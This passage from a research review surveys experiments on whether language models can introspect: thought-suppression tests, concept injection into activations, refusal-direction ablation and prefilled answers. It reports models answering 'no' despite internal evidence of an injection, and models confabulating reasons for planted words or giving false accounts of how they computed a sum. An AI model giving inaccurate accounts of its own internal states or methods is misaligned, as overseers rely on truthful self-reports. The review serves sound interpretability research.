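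These examples suggest that a banned concept stays available in the activations for the prompt and becomes active again when the text comes close to it. The France experiment supports the claim about reactivation, because avoiding France depended on having its vector. Experimenters could test the idea by probing only the words the model writes about a kitchen, to see whether activation for "knife" peaks near the mention of the chopping board.

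The concept may also take a form that the usual vector misses. A reader who commented on *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* suggested that a model might represent "avoid bread" along a very different direction from "the topic is bread". Experimenters build concept vectors from prompts like "Tell me about bread", which would capture only the topic. The reading could then be low even though the model still represented what it was avoiding. Nobody seems to have looked for a separate "avoid" direction. One way would be to train a probe to distinguish bans on bread from bans on other things, then test it on bans that describe bread without naming it.

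### Is this the white bear effect?

Three papers compare these results with Wegner's white bear experiment, and there is some reason for the comparison. Telling a model to avoid a concept usually makes the concept more active than if the prompt had never mentioned it, just as people rarely think of white bears until someone brings them up. But any mention of a concept would have this effect, so the result is weak evidence about suppression.

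Wegner's theory also predicts that people who try to suppress a thought while busy with something else will have it more often than people who are trying to have it. In the pooled human studies, this happened only when people had a second task, and suppression worked when they didn't.

The models behave like people who are not given a second task. In every copying test, the concept was weaker when the model was told "don't think" than when it was told "think". Ramnauth and Scassellati tested for the stronger effect, in which banning a concept makes it easier to detect than an instruction to include it does, but did not find it consistently.

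A fair comparison would require giving the model more to do. Mann and colleagues treated the text after the ban as a form of mental load, which Wegner's theory predicts should strengthen the rebound. They wrote that longer text intensifies the rebound, but in their detailed results it usually faded quickly as the text got longer. In 26 of 27 combinations of model and text type, it fell to half its peak less than a quarter of the way through the range of text lengths.

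Two other experiments had models do math while thinking about a concept. *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* replaced copying with algebra problems of increasing difficulty. The models got more answers wrong, but a concept they were told to think about stayed active. The Anthropic researchers had Claude hold a concept in mind and work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence. The concept was barely affected, but the answer to the calculation reached the lens's top five on 72% of trials, down from 95% when the calculation was the only extra task.

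Neither result shows what happens to a forbidden concept when the model is also busy with another task. The natural next step is to tell a model to avoid a concept while it does the sum. If avoiding a concept uses some limited capacity, the concept should appear more often when the sum takes up that capacity.

The human and model studies also measure different things. Wegner's students rang a bell when they noticed themselves thinking of a white bear, whereas researchers count a concept as present in a model when a vector, a probe or a lens detects it, whether or not the model could notice it. If Wegner could have recorded every faint activation in the students' brains, he might have detected the white bear far more often than they rang the bell. The model results could therefore look stronger than the human ones only because the measurement is more sensitive.

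### Does the model register that it has failed?

A model that can't keep a concept inactive might still represent that failure. The Anthropic researchers looked for signs of this in a Claude *base model*, which had been trained only to predict text, and in its *post-trained* version, which had been trained further to act as an assistant.

Both versions copied a fixed sentence while told to think, or not to think, about each of 40 concepts, and both copied it perfectly every time. Thirty of the concepts were famous names, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and ten were common nouns. Suppression nearly always failed with the wording used here, since the forbidden concept reached the lens's top five at some point in almost every trial.

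Other words appeared too. Under "don't think", the lens often listed "damn" or words beginning with "fail".

| In the lens's top five at some copied token | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| A word beginning with "fail" | 17% of trials | 93% of trials |
| "damn" | 30% of trials | 82% of trials |

Neither word appeared on any trial in which the model was told to think about the concept, so the words don't appear in the lens whenever a model copies a sentence while thinking about something else.

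The researchers tentatively call this a trace of metacognition, meaning that the model represents a judgment about its own thinking. Such a judgment would come close to meeting Lindsey's fourth criterion for introspection. But they consider this more speculative than their other evidence of self-monitoring. They have not shown that the failure causes the words, which could instead be a response to the instruction.

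That alternative is worth taking seriously. "Don't think of an elephant" is a familiar joke that usually ends with the listener thinking of an elephant. A model could learn from ordinary text that people tend to fail at this instruction, without detecting any failure of its own. The base model's lower rates are consistent with this.

Post-training could then strengthen the association, because it makes a model react more to what it reads. In another experiment by the same researchers, a user mentioned in passing that they had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol. While the post-trained model was still reading the message, the lens showed "dangerous" and "WARNING". For the base model, it showed words like "pain" and "feels". "Damn" might likewise be a reaction to an instruction that is hard to follow.

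The experiment can't separate these explanations because suppression succeeded too rarely to check whether the failure words go away when the model succeeds. Experimenters could create successes by ablating the Golden Gate Bridge vector at the copied tokens while leaving the instruction in place. If "damn" and "fail" then disappeared, they would depend on the intruding concept. If they stayed, the instruction alone would be enough to produce them.

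Experimenters could learn just as much from the reverse test, in which they tell the model to think about the bridge and then ablate the bridge vector so that it fails. If the words accompany failure in general, they should appear here too, even though the instruction forbids nothing.

### The question nobody asked

In these experiments, the researchers never asked the models whether the forbidden concept had come to mind. They measured what the models represented, and the models produced only word probabilities, descriptions and copied sentences. So the results show what a truthful report would have to match, but not whether models give truthful reports.

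The missing experiment would be simple to run. Experimenters would tell a model not to think about a concept while it copies a sentence, and record its activations at the copied tokens. They would then ask, "Did the thing you were told not to think about come to mind while you were writing?" Neither the question nor a yes-or-no answer names the concept. Over many trials, the experimenters would compare the answers with the recordings.

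The main danger in asking a model whether a banned concept stays active is that the answer is easy to guess. Anyone who knows that people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one would say yes, and in the 40-concept experiment a model that always said yes would have been right nearly every time. Gemma 3 27B would be a better subject, because bans leave so little trace in its activations. If it were told to avoid blood and said that it couldn't help thinking about it, it would probably be imitating how people describe the experience. Before concluding this, experimenters would have to rule out a separate "avoid blood" direction in its activations.

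A stricter version would change the activations and leave the text alone. While the model copies the sentence, experimenters would add the forbidden concept's vector in some trials, and an unrelated concept's vector of the same strength or nothing in others. They could also block attention from the answer to the ban, although the copied tokens might still carry some information about it. If only the forbidden concept's vector made the model say yes more often, its report would depend on what was active while it copied the sentence.

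The experimenters could also ask the model at which word the concept was most active. In Gemma, concepts under a "think" instruction were strongest at words like "the" and "of", where the concept could plausibly have come next. With "They watched the sunset from the rooftop", the concept vectors were strongest after "They watched the". A model that correctly named the word where the concept was strongest would be much less likely to be guessing than one that correctly answered yes. The text-only reader would also need to know about this pattern, since it makes some words better guesses than others.

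Repeated "no" answers would be harder to interpret, because the model may only be giving the answer that fits the ban. Asking the same question after the instruction "think about the bridge" would help, because "yes" is then the answer that fits the instruction. If the model answers "yes" after that instruction and "no" after the ban, regardless of its activations, its answers reflect the instructions it was given.

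## Can a model tell that its activations have been altered?

If experimenters add a concept to a model's activations and leave the text alone, the model can't identify the concept from what it reads. Lindsey tested Claude models this way in 2025. The experiments test whether a change inside the model that doesn't appear in the text can affect what the model says about itself. They don't answer the further question of whether a model can report a concept it is avoiding, because Lindsey didn't forbid the models to think or write about anything.

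### Injecting a concept

Lindsey tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials, then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On injection trials, Lindsey adds a concept vector to the residual stream at one layer, starting just before the question and continuing while the model answers. On control trials, Lindsey adds nothing.

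Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grades the answers. To succeed, the tested model must report a thought before it mentions the concept, and then name the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that had already begun writing about bread could infer the injection from its own words.

Lindsey tried 50 concepts at a range of layers and strengths. The best layer was about two thirds of the way through the network, where Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. Opus 4 did about as well. The publicly released versions of Claude made no false claims in 100 control trials.

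Twenty percent of 50 trials is only ten successes, which is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 33%. Picking the best layer and strength after seeing the results also inflates the figure somewhat. But the false-positive rate is unlikely to be above 3%, so chance can't explain the difference.

The vector may make the model more likely to talk about bread, and saying "yes" may be the easiest way to bring it up. To test this, Lindsey told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could then also bring up bread after a "no", but it still succeeded on 18% of trials.

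Explaining the set-up mattered much more. When Lindsey asked only, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept. Lindsey also warns that models still usually fail and may make up the details they add. For example, Opus 4.1 described one injected thought as "overly intense", which the experiment could not check.

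### Taking a concept away

An avoided concept has more in common with a missing one than with an added one. Lindsey's closest test used negated vectors, for example subtracting the bread vector instead of adding it. At a suitable strength, subtracting a vector made the model report an injected thought about as often as adding one did. Random vectors worked much less well. They had to be as long as a concept vector at four times the usual strength, and even then the model reported only 9 of 100.

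The model's words for negated and random vectors included "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", with no visible pattern. Lindsey suspects the model made them up, though it may still have detected that something had changed.

But subtracting a vector doesn't necessarily remove a concept. The prompt about injected thoughts has nothing to do with bread, so the activations contain little of the bread vector. Subtracting a large amount of it pushes the activations far in the opposite direction, into a region with no obvious meaning. Ablation would remove only what was there, which in this prompt is almost nothing.

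A better test would start with a prompt that makes the concept active. Experimenters could ask for a description of a kitchen, ablate the knife vector while the model writes, and then ask whether anything had been removed from its activations. In other trials they would ablate an unrelated vector or nothing. This task might be harder than Lindsey's, because ablating a concept usually disturbs the activations less than a strong injection.

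### From a disturbance to a "yes"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how such reports arise in Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37. The model reported an injected thought on about 39% of these trials, whether or not it named the right concept, and on no control trials.

Researchers looked for the components responsible for detection by rerunning injection trials with one component's output set to its average without an injection. Resetting attention layers made little difference. The MLP in layer 45 (the part of the layer that processes the vector at each position separately) mattered most, and resetting it lowered detection from 39% to 24%.

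They then split the computation of the MLPs into features, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a *transcoder*. Some features, which they call *gates*, push the model towards answering "no". Gates are strongest when nothing has been injected, and many of them also respond to negative answers in ordinary text. Features in earlier layers, called *evidence carriers*, respond to disturbances and weaken the gates. Each carrier responds to a push in its own direction. One of the carriers for "granite" is a feature for geological terms, while others are for things as general as interjections.

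A gate with only two carriers shows how this works. Let δ be the disturbance and d a direction in activation space:

e₁ = ReLU(d·δ), e₂ = ReLU(−d·δ), g = ReLU(g₀ − w(e₁ + e₂))

The carrier e₁ responds to pushes along d and e₂ to pushes against it, g₀ is the gate's normal strength, and w is how much the carriers weaken it. With no disturbance, the gate stays at g₀ and the model answers "no". A push in either direction activates one of the carriers, which weakens the gate. The strongest gate in Gemma behaves like this, although it has a vast number of carriers for many directions. If Claude has similar gates, they would explain why negated vectors worked about as well as ordinary ones, and how a model can detect a disturbance without identifying whether a concept was added or removed.

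Macar and colleagues checked that the gates influence the answer. When they injected a concept but held the top gates at their normal values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they set the gates to their injection values without injecting a concept, the model falsely reported a thought on up to 25% of trials. Changing the features that push hardest towards "yes" had almost no effect. Gemma therefore seems to report an injection mainly because something has switched off its default "no".

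In the J-space experiments, by contrast, reports of injected concepts depended heavily on a small set of attention heads. Those heads may matter more for naming the concept than for detecting the injection. Macar and colleagues found that naming depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. Claude and Gemma may also work differently.

The circuit seems to develop after the model has learned to predict text. The base version of Gemma reported an injected thought on about 40% of trials whether or not there was one, and its gates responded much less to injections. Macar and colleagues also tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published versions from each stage of training. The ability to detect injections appeared after *direct preference optimization*, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Before that stage, OLMo reported thoughts more often on control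 trials than on injection trials. So this training seems to help largely by teaching the model to answer "no" reliably when nothing has been injected.

### When "no" hides a signal

But a model can also give its default "no" despite evidence against it. Gemma reported an injection of "trees" 97% of the time but never reported an injection of "monuments". The carriers were active and weakened the gate in both cases, but they apparently didn't weaken it enough for "monuments".

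Macar and colleagues suspected that learning to refuse requests had also taught models to deny having thoughts. Earlier research had found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations. They ablated this direction in Gemma and injected concepts at half the strength they used elsewhere.

| | Original model | Refusal direction ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a thought when there was an injection | 10.8% | 63.8% |
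| Reported a thought and named the concept correctly | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| Reported a thought when there was no injection | 0% | 7.3% |

Detection rose nearly sixfold, but the model also produced some false positives. Four other open models showed similar results. Lindsey had likewise found that some versions of Claude that had been trained to avoid refusals were too quick to report injected thoughts when there were none.

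The ablation may have made the model better at detecting injections or only more willing to report them. The measure d′ from the third section helps to separate these. With the refusal direction ablated, d′ is z(0.638) − z(0.073), or 1.81. The formula doesn't work for a false positive rate of exactly zero, so the original model's d′ depends on its true rate. It was 1.85 if that rate was one in a thousand and 1.09 if it was one in a hundred. The ablation may therefore have improved detection, or it may only have lowered the threshold for saying "yes", in which case the original model already had the information and said "no" anyway.

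In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a clearer case in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. They fixed the text of a conversation's opening exchange in advance and injected a concept vector only while the model processed that exchange. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message. The text didn't reflect the injection and the vector was no longer being added, so the model's only evidence was what attention retrieved from the altered positions.

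With a plain question, the model's probability of answering "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Its answers therefore gave almost no sign of the injection, but the logit lens showed a clear difference in earlier layers. The difference emerged around layer 48 and was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100%. That probability then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

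Changing the prompt made the model's answer reflect some of this signal. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a short document explaining how a model can access its earlier activations. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection, but only to 0.8% without one. The content of the document mattered, since meaningless filler of the same length had little effect with this question.

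Pearson-Vogel and colleagues don't know why the signal fades. Training may have taught the model not to claim unusual abilities, or text about AI may have taught it that language models have none. The model may also answer "no" by default when a question is unlike anything it has seen. Finally, the last layers may correct a premature "yes", but the document made the final answers more accurate, which counts against this explanation.

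Qwen's plain "no" isn't sincere by the definition in the first section, because the model contains information about the injection that it could report if prompted differently. But nothing suggests it was trying to deceive anyone. When a model says "I am not avoiding anything", that could also come from a habit of answering "no" to questions about its internal states. To rule this out, experimenters can measure the probability of "yes" as well as recording the answer, apply a lens to earlier layers, and ask the question in several ways.

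Rewording a question can make a model's answers less reliable. The wording that drew the most accurate answers from Qwen asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", without mentioning injection. Averaged over injection and control trials, 68% to 84% of its answers were correct, compared with 42% to 70% for the accurate description. But when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues combined the accurate description with a poetic text about attention, the model said "yes" 47% of the time with no injection, and an injection made "yes" *less* likely. The informative document had the opposite effect on Llama 3.3 70B, lowering its accuracy from 75% to 38%. A prompt that reveals a hidden signal in one model may produce nonsense in another, so experimenters need control trials for every wording and every model.

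### Does an injection just make "yes" more likely?

A "yes" means little if the injection would have made the model say "yes" to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B in *Detecting the Disturbance* (2026). They measured the difference between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" on a question about injected thoughts and on other questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

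The injections changed both differences by almost exactly the same amount. At the strongest setting in the first layer, the difference rose by 3.19 points for the question about thoughts and by 3.22 for the factual questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two changes had a correlation of 0.999. The small model's apparent ability to answer the yes-or-no question came entirely from a general shift towards "yes".

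Lindsey checked whether injections make Opus 4.1 more likely to say "yes" in general by asking it unrelated questions whose answer was "no". Injections didn't produce more "yes" answers. *Introspection or entropy?*, a post about 14 open models, argues that counting answers can miss a shift. Suppose an injection adds 4 to the logit difference between "yes" and "no". If the question about thoughts starts at −3, the probability of "yes" rises from 5% to 73%. If "Is the Earth flat?" starts at −10, the same shift raises the probability only from 0.005% to 0.25%, so the model still answers "no".

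The post's own measurements suggest that injections make models less certain, rather than specifically more inclined to say "yes". Injections tended to push the score difference towards zero from either side. For several models, an injection made "no" more likely in answer to "Is the Earth round?" Averaged over all 14 models, injections shifted the score difference no more for the question about thoughts than for the factual questions. In some models, though, the shift was 3 or 4 points larger for the question about thoughts, and in others it was almost 3 points smaller.

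Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation for Gemma 3 27B. If an injection only brought the scores for "yes" and "no" closer together, "yes" would never become more likely than "no", yet Gemma detected "trees" 97% of the time. Macar and colleagues also tested whether some vectors might promote "yes" directly. They found the direction that best separated the concepts Gemma usually detected from those it usually missed. In the vectors for detected concepts, they then replaced either the component along this direction or the rest of the vector with the corresponding part from a missed concept. Detection fell from 66% to 39% when they replaced the component, and to 44% when they replaced the rest. If a single "yes" direction explained detection, only the first replacement would have lowered it.

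They also subtracted one concept's vector from another's and injected the result and its reverse. Among pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected, both versions led to a report 23% of the time. Reversing a vector that promotes "yes" should make it promote "no", so a single direction can't explain this either.

However, the objection could still hold if the gates support "no" answers in general. A disturbance that weakens them should then make the model less sure that the Earth isn't flat, even if it has enough other reasons to say so. The fairest comparison is therefore with questions where the model's "no" is about as weak as it is for the question about injected thoughts. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues came close to this by testing questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Injections changed the probability of "yes" by up to 26 percentage points for these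 questions, compared with 39 for the question about injected thoughts. In several versions of the prompt, the probability changed more for the questions people often get wrong. A loss of certainty could therefore account for much of the effect in Qwen.

Experimenters can avoid the problem by asking a question that can't be answered with "yes". Hahami and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences, injected a concept into its activations for one of them, and asked it which one. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When they injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths, it identified the stronger injection up to 83% of the time. So the same model that failed the yes-or-no test had usable information about where the injection was.

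The model could identify the altered sentence only when the injection was in the first few layers. Hahami and colleagues think that later injections leave the model too few layers to use the signal. A simpler mechanism may also contribute. An altered sentence may attract attention, which would make its number a more likely answer to almost any question. One could test this by asking which sentence mentions an animal and checking whether the injection changes that answer too.

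This format would suit tests of whether models can report avoided concepts. While a model writes ten sentences, experimenters could add the forbidden concept to its activations during one of them, then ask the model in which sentence the concept came to mind. A general tendency to say "yes" or "no" wouldn't affect the answer.

### Odd activations and odd prompts

Even if a report depends on the disturbance, the model may only be detecting that something is odd. Nothing unusual happens on the control trials in Lindsey's experiment, so a model that says "yes" whenever its state is unusual gives the same answers as one that recognises tampering. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they altered nothing inside the model but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

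Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with a fair number of correct detections and few false positives on ordinary trials. But both often reported an injected thought when the prompt was strange and nothing had been injected. That could be a reasonable answer, since their only options were an injection or nothing, so Singh and colleagues added the option of saying that the text had been manipulated. Llama still chose an injection most of the time, whatever had happened, and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B also largely passed the simpler test and failed this one.

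Pearson-Vogel and colleagues similarly found that Qwen did about as well when they wrongly told it that they had retrained its weights as when they correctly described an injection. They accept that their results don't show second-order computation and claim only that the model can report an intervention.

Another of Lindsey's experiments partly answers the objection. Lindsey injected a word such as "bread" while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. All the Claude models could do both far more often than chance. They didn't mistake the injected concept for part of the text. But each question specified whether to report the sentence or the thought, so the model never had to work out whether a thought came from the text or from tampering.

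A user who only wants to know what a model is avoiding may not care whether the concept came from a prompt, training or an experimenter. Singh and colleagues agree that a system could truly monitor its own states without knowing where those states came from.

But if models detect only what is odd, they would miss most avoided concepts, because these usually fit their context. "Bread" is out of place in a conversation about interpretability research, but "knife" is normally active in a description of a kitchen, so a mechanism that responds to oddness would not detect it. Such a mechanism would also miss a concept that a model has learned to avoid in training, because the concept's activations would be normal for that model and there would be no undisturbed state to compare them with.

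One of Lindsey's experiments shows that a model can fail to notice an alteration to its activations when the alteration explains a strange answer. Lindsey asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote the answer for it, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When Lindsey then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. In other trials, Lindsey injected "bread" into the activations for the text before the answer. The model was then much more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up reasons why bread had come to mind.

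That experiment also suggests that the model uses its earlier activations to judge what it meant to say, because injecting "bread" after the answer had no such effect. The injection worked best a little over halfway through the network and was ineffective at the layer that had worked best for detecting injected thoughts. Claude therefore seems to use different mechanisms to detect injected thoughts and to judge what it meant to say. A model that is bad at noticing injections might still be able to say whether it meant to leave something out.

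### Which models can do it?

Replication results vary widely. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports that this open model never met Lindsey's full criterion, even after a search over layers and strengths. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports null results for eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since Gemma succeeds with 27 billion parameters, far fewer than Llama's 405 billion.

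Null results are hard to interpret because they can depend heavily on the prompt. Singh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an intervention. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also got weak results from this model when they asked a plain question: its accuracy was 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. But when they added any of five documents to the prompt, even filler text, its accuracy was between 79% and 94%. A model that fails with one prompt may still have a signal that the prompt doesn't bring out, like the one found in the earlier layers of the smaller Qwen model. But researchers who try many prompts, layers and intervention strengths will find some that seem to work only by chance, so they need to confirm their results on new trials.

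The prompt also matters less for some models than for others. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B kept a moderate detection rate with no false positives across several wordings, including one in which Macar and colleagues told the models that injections were rarer than they really were and asked them to be conservative. Both did worse, with more false positives, when the researchers didn't mention injections and just asked the models whether they noticed anything unusual.

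*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) reviews a year of this research and repeats existing experiments on a wide range of models. It also examines how far a model's picture of itself as an AI leads it to deny mental states, and how much of the evidence simpler explanations could account for. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that factors other than introspection can explain much of what looks like it. He thinks this generally undermines the case for introspection but doesn't settle the question.

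Shiller's conclusion seems right for open models as a group, but it does less to undermine the narrower claim that the reports depend on the model's activations. Gemma's gates and carriers are evidence for that claim, even if they only detect unusual activity. The Claude models are the strongest candidates for doing more than that, but outsiders can't inject vectors into them. Shiller therefore argues that researchers with access have to show that their models are different.

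Anthropic could run two of the missing tests on Claude. The first would measure how far injections shift the scores for "yes" and "no" on the question about thoughts, and on unrelated questions where Claude's "no" is equally weak. The second would add the prompt about an obsession and give Claude the option to report it. If injections shifted the scores much further on the question about thoughts than on the others, and Claude could tell an injection from a strange prompt, neither a general loss of certainty nor a simple alarm would explain the results well.

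## When a model names an internal concept, is it reading or guessing?

A model that says "I notice an injected thought about bread" is claiming both that a thought was injected and that the thought is about bread. The first claim may rest on a signal inside the model even if the second is a guess.

### Noticing without naming

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that large open models can detect a disturbance without detecting which concept caused it, which is what they mean by "content-agnostic". They repeated Lindsey's test with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported a thought in 4% to 54% of trials but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. Llama reported a thought in 4% to 32% and named the right concept in 1% to 13%. Neither model reported a thought in control trials. The Llama result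 conflicts with the failed replication on the same model, perhaps because Lederman and Mahowald left out incoherent answers and accepted loosely related words as correct names.

When Qwen reported a thought but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. In both models, the wrong answers tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

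Other models also answer "apple" when no concept has been injected. Some versions of Claude falsely claimed to detect thoughts when Lindsey had injected nothing, and one version's most common answers were "apple" and "elephant". In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) pushed Gemma 3 27B towards answering "yes" without injecting a concept, and its answers included "apple" and "happiness".

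"Apple" seems to be Qwen's default word. When asked to "Name a word", Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97%. But Llama gives "apple" only 0.01% for the same request, so a general bias toward "apple" can't explain Llama's guesses.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model with some access to the injected concept should make near misses, such as "river" for "oceans", whereas the wrong names were unrelated to the concept. However, they had told their grader to count related words as correct, so near misses could hardly appear among the wrong names. Qwen's many wrong answers of "apple" show that it often had no usable information about the concept, but they don't rule out that it sometimes did.

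In their second experiment, they gave the model a hint before asking about injected thoughts by replacing its "Ok." with the name of the concept, such as "Bread." Without an injection, the hint never made a model report a thought. With an injection, it improved naming more than detection. Qwen's rate of correct names rose from 6% to 24% at one layer, while its detection rate rose by at most 11 percentage points at any layer. Anyone who knew that a thought had been injected could have guessed the concept from the hint, since "Bread." is an odd reply to an explanation of an experiment.

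Qwen also gave wrong names sooner than right ones. Wrong names appeared about 12 words into its answer, while right names appeared after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 words when it was at layer 35. Lederman and Mahowald think the model gives a default answer unless the injection has time to overcome it. But a model with access to the concept might also describe it vaguely before naming it. When Lindsey injected "poetry", Claude Opus 4.1 first mentioned "something arriving from outside", then "language itself", and then poetry. By that point, it could also have picked up clues from its own words.

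Even a model's ability to notice an injected concept is less certain than its detection rates suggest. Lederman and Mahowald injected a concept into Qwen while it read a transcript in which a researcher asks *another* model about injected thoughts. Qwen had no evidence about the other model, yet with injections at many layers, it reported an injected thought in that model about as often as in itself. At other layers, it reported injections in itself much more often, which they first took as evidence of direct access. They withdrew that interpretation after finding that longer questions about Qwen itself also lowered its detection rate at those layers. Prompt length may therefore explain much of the gap.

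### Does the injection itself supply the name?

According to Lederman and Mahowald, an injection has two separate effects. It creates a disturbance that leads the model to answer "yes", and it makes the model more likely to output the injected word, as steering normally does.

Suppose the model has written "The thought is about", and it scores "apple" four points higher than "bread" as the next word. "Apple" is then about 55 times as likely (e⁴ ≈ 55). If the injection raises the score of "bread" by three points, "apple" is still 2.7 times as likely, and the model will probably guess wrong. If the injection raises it by five points, "bread" becomes 2.7 times as likely as "apple". The model can then name the right concept without representing anything like "my injected thought is about bread".

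A name produced this way is still grounded, because a different vector would have led to a different name. It is neither a default guess nor the result of the model examining its own state. Lindsey doesn't claim much more for the naming, and finds it unsurprising that a steered model talks about the concept after saying that it notices a thought.

To test the account, Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the question, before Qwen began to answer. Detection hardly changed. Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was at layer 50 or later, as the account predicts. There was no significant drop for injections between layers 20 and 40, so the effects that led to the right name must have been in place before the answer began.

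Macar and colleagues' work on Gemma 3 27B supports the separation between noticing and naming. They tested naming by writing the "yes" for the model and having it complete the sentence "The thought is about". Naming generally improved as they moved the injection to later layers, whereas detection was best in the middle layers. Restoring the gates, the features behind Gemma's default "no", cut detection by about three quarters but lowered correct naming only from 58% to 46%. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied a different task in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* and also found separate attention heads for reporting a change and for saying where in the text it occurred.

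Separate mechanisms don't show that the model reads the concept, though. A late injection leaves few layers for reading it, but acts more directly on the choice of the next word. If steering supplied the name, we would therefore expect better naming after late injections.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues compared the two possibilities in models that process both images and text. They showed Gemma a blank grey image and injected a concept while it answered. When asked about injected thoughts, Gemma reported an injection and gave the exact word in 31% of trials. They also asked for the first word that came to mind under the same injection, and Gemma gave the injected word in only 3%. If the injection simply made Gemma more likely to say the word, the two rates should have been closer.

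However, the two questions may have different default answers. Qwen's probability of saying "apple" is 97% for "Name a word" but only 2% for "Pick a random word". Gemma may have a strong default for "the first word that comes to mind" that the injection couldn't overcome. A fairer comparison would be to inject the concept into Gemma and ask it to name a thought injected into *another* model.

None of the other models in the comparison named concepts more often when asked about thoughts than when asked for the first word that came to mind. Qwen3-VL-8B clearly noticed injections without naming them, reporting one in 61% of trials but giving the exact word in only 3%, compared with 9% when asked for the first word. Gemma's ability was also fragile. Its success rate, counting close matches as well as exact words, fell from 35% to 3% when the image showed an unrelated object. Naming an avoided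 concept could be similarly hard while describing a kitchen, when many other concepts are active.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B choose the injected concept from a numbered list of nine, after they had stopped injecting it. With the best of their prompts, the logit lens near the end of the network gave the right number a probability of 99.9% for "programming", 89% for "death" and 86% for "truth". It never picked out "cats" or "bread". Because the answer was a number, the injection couldn't have worked just by making the concept's word more likely. But Lederman and Mahowald object that the injection's lingering effects could make an item on the list stand out without the model recognising it as an injected thought. One could check by asking the model to choose any item it likes. If it still chooses "programming", the original result is only weak evidence that it recognised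 the thought.

These correct answers are at least unlike default guesses, which tend to be common, concrete words. Claude Opus 4.1 was also best at naming abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", which a model that guesses "apple" by default would rarely name by chance. In such cases, the injected concept almost certainly influenced the answer. But none of the experiments shows that the model represented the concept as its own thought before naming it.

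### Owning a word that someone else wrote

Lindsey's prefill experiment, described in the previous section, is the closest counterpart to choice blindness that also tests a model's internal state. Lindsey put a word in Claude's response, then asked Claude whether it had meant to say it.

Claude was more likely to accept the word as intended if Lindsey had injected the matching concept beforehand. Injecting an unrelated concept didn't have the same effect, so a general disturbance can't explain the result. Lindsey suggests that attention heads may check whether the word in the answer matches the one the model was about to produce, and that a match leads the model to accept the word as intended.

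The comparison with people is imperfect because most people failed to notice they were holding the wrong photograph, while Claude usually disowned the planted word. Claude tended to accept the word only when Lindsey had also altered the evidence of what it had been about to say. For a person, this would be like swapping the photograph and also altering her memory of choosing it.

Claude's answer after an injection combines a grounded report with an invented reason. "I meant to say it" depended on the model's earlier activations, but it was false because Lindsey had written the word. A grounded report is therefore only as reliable as the internal state it draws on. The model then explained how the sentence had brought the word to mind, although it hadn't. In one of Lindsey's examples, the explanation was plausible and the model gave it confidently. In the other, it was so odd that the model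 backed away from it. How good the explanation was depended on how easily the model could connect the word to the sentence, not on what had happened inside the model.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) is closer to the original experiment with photographs, but it tests only what models say. The researchers told fifteen chat models that they had made choices they hadn't, while the real choices were still in the conversation. Six models almost always noticed the error. Four others were more likely to accept the false choice when the reasoning was removed from their original answer. For DeepSeek-R1, acceptance rose from 1.5% to 52%. These four models seem to have relied partly on written reasoning that any reader could use.

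Formatting can also reveal that an answer was planted. In an example from *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model reported that someone may have altered its text, citing missing spaces after some commas and full stops. It added that the content was something it might say. A careful reader could have reached the same conclusion without seeing the model's activations.

### Describing its own methods

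A model's account of how it did something can be accurate or entirely made up. A well-known false account comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the size of the sum while another worked out that its last digit was 5. When the researchers asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

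Almost anyone would guess that explanation, even without seeing the model's activations. The model presumably learned the explanation from text about arithmetic, but it learned to add by being trained to predict the right answer. Nothing in that training requires the explanation to match its method of adding.

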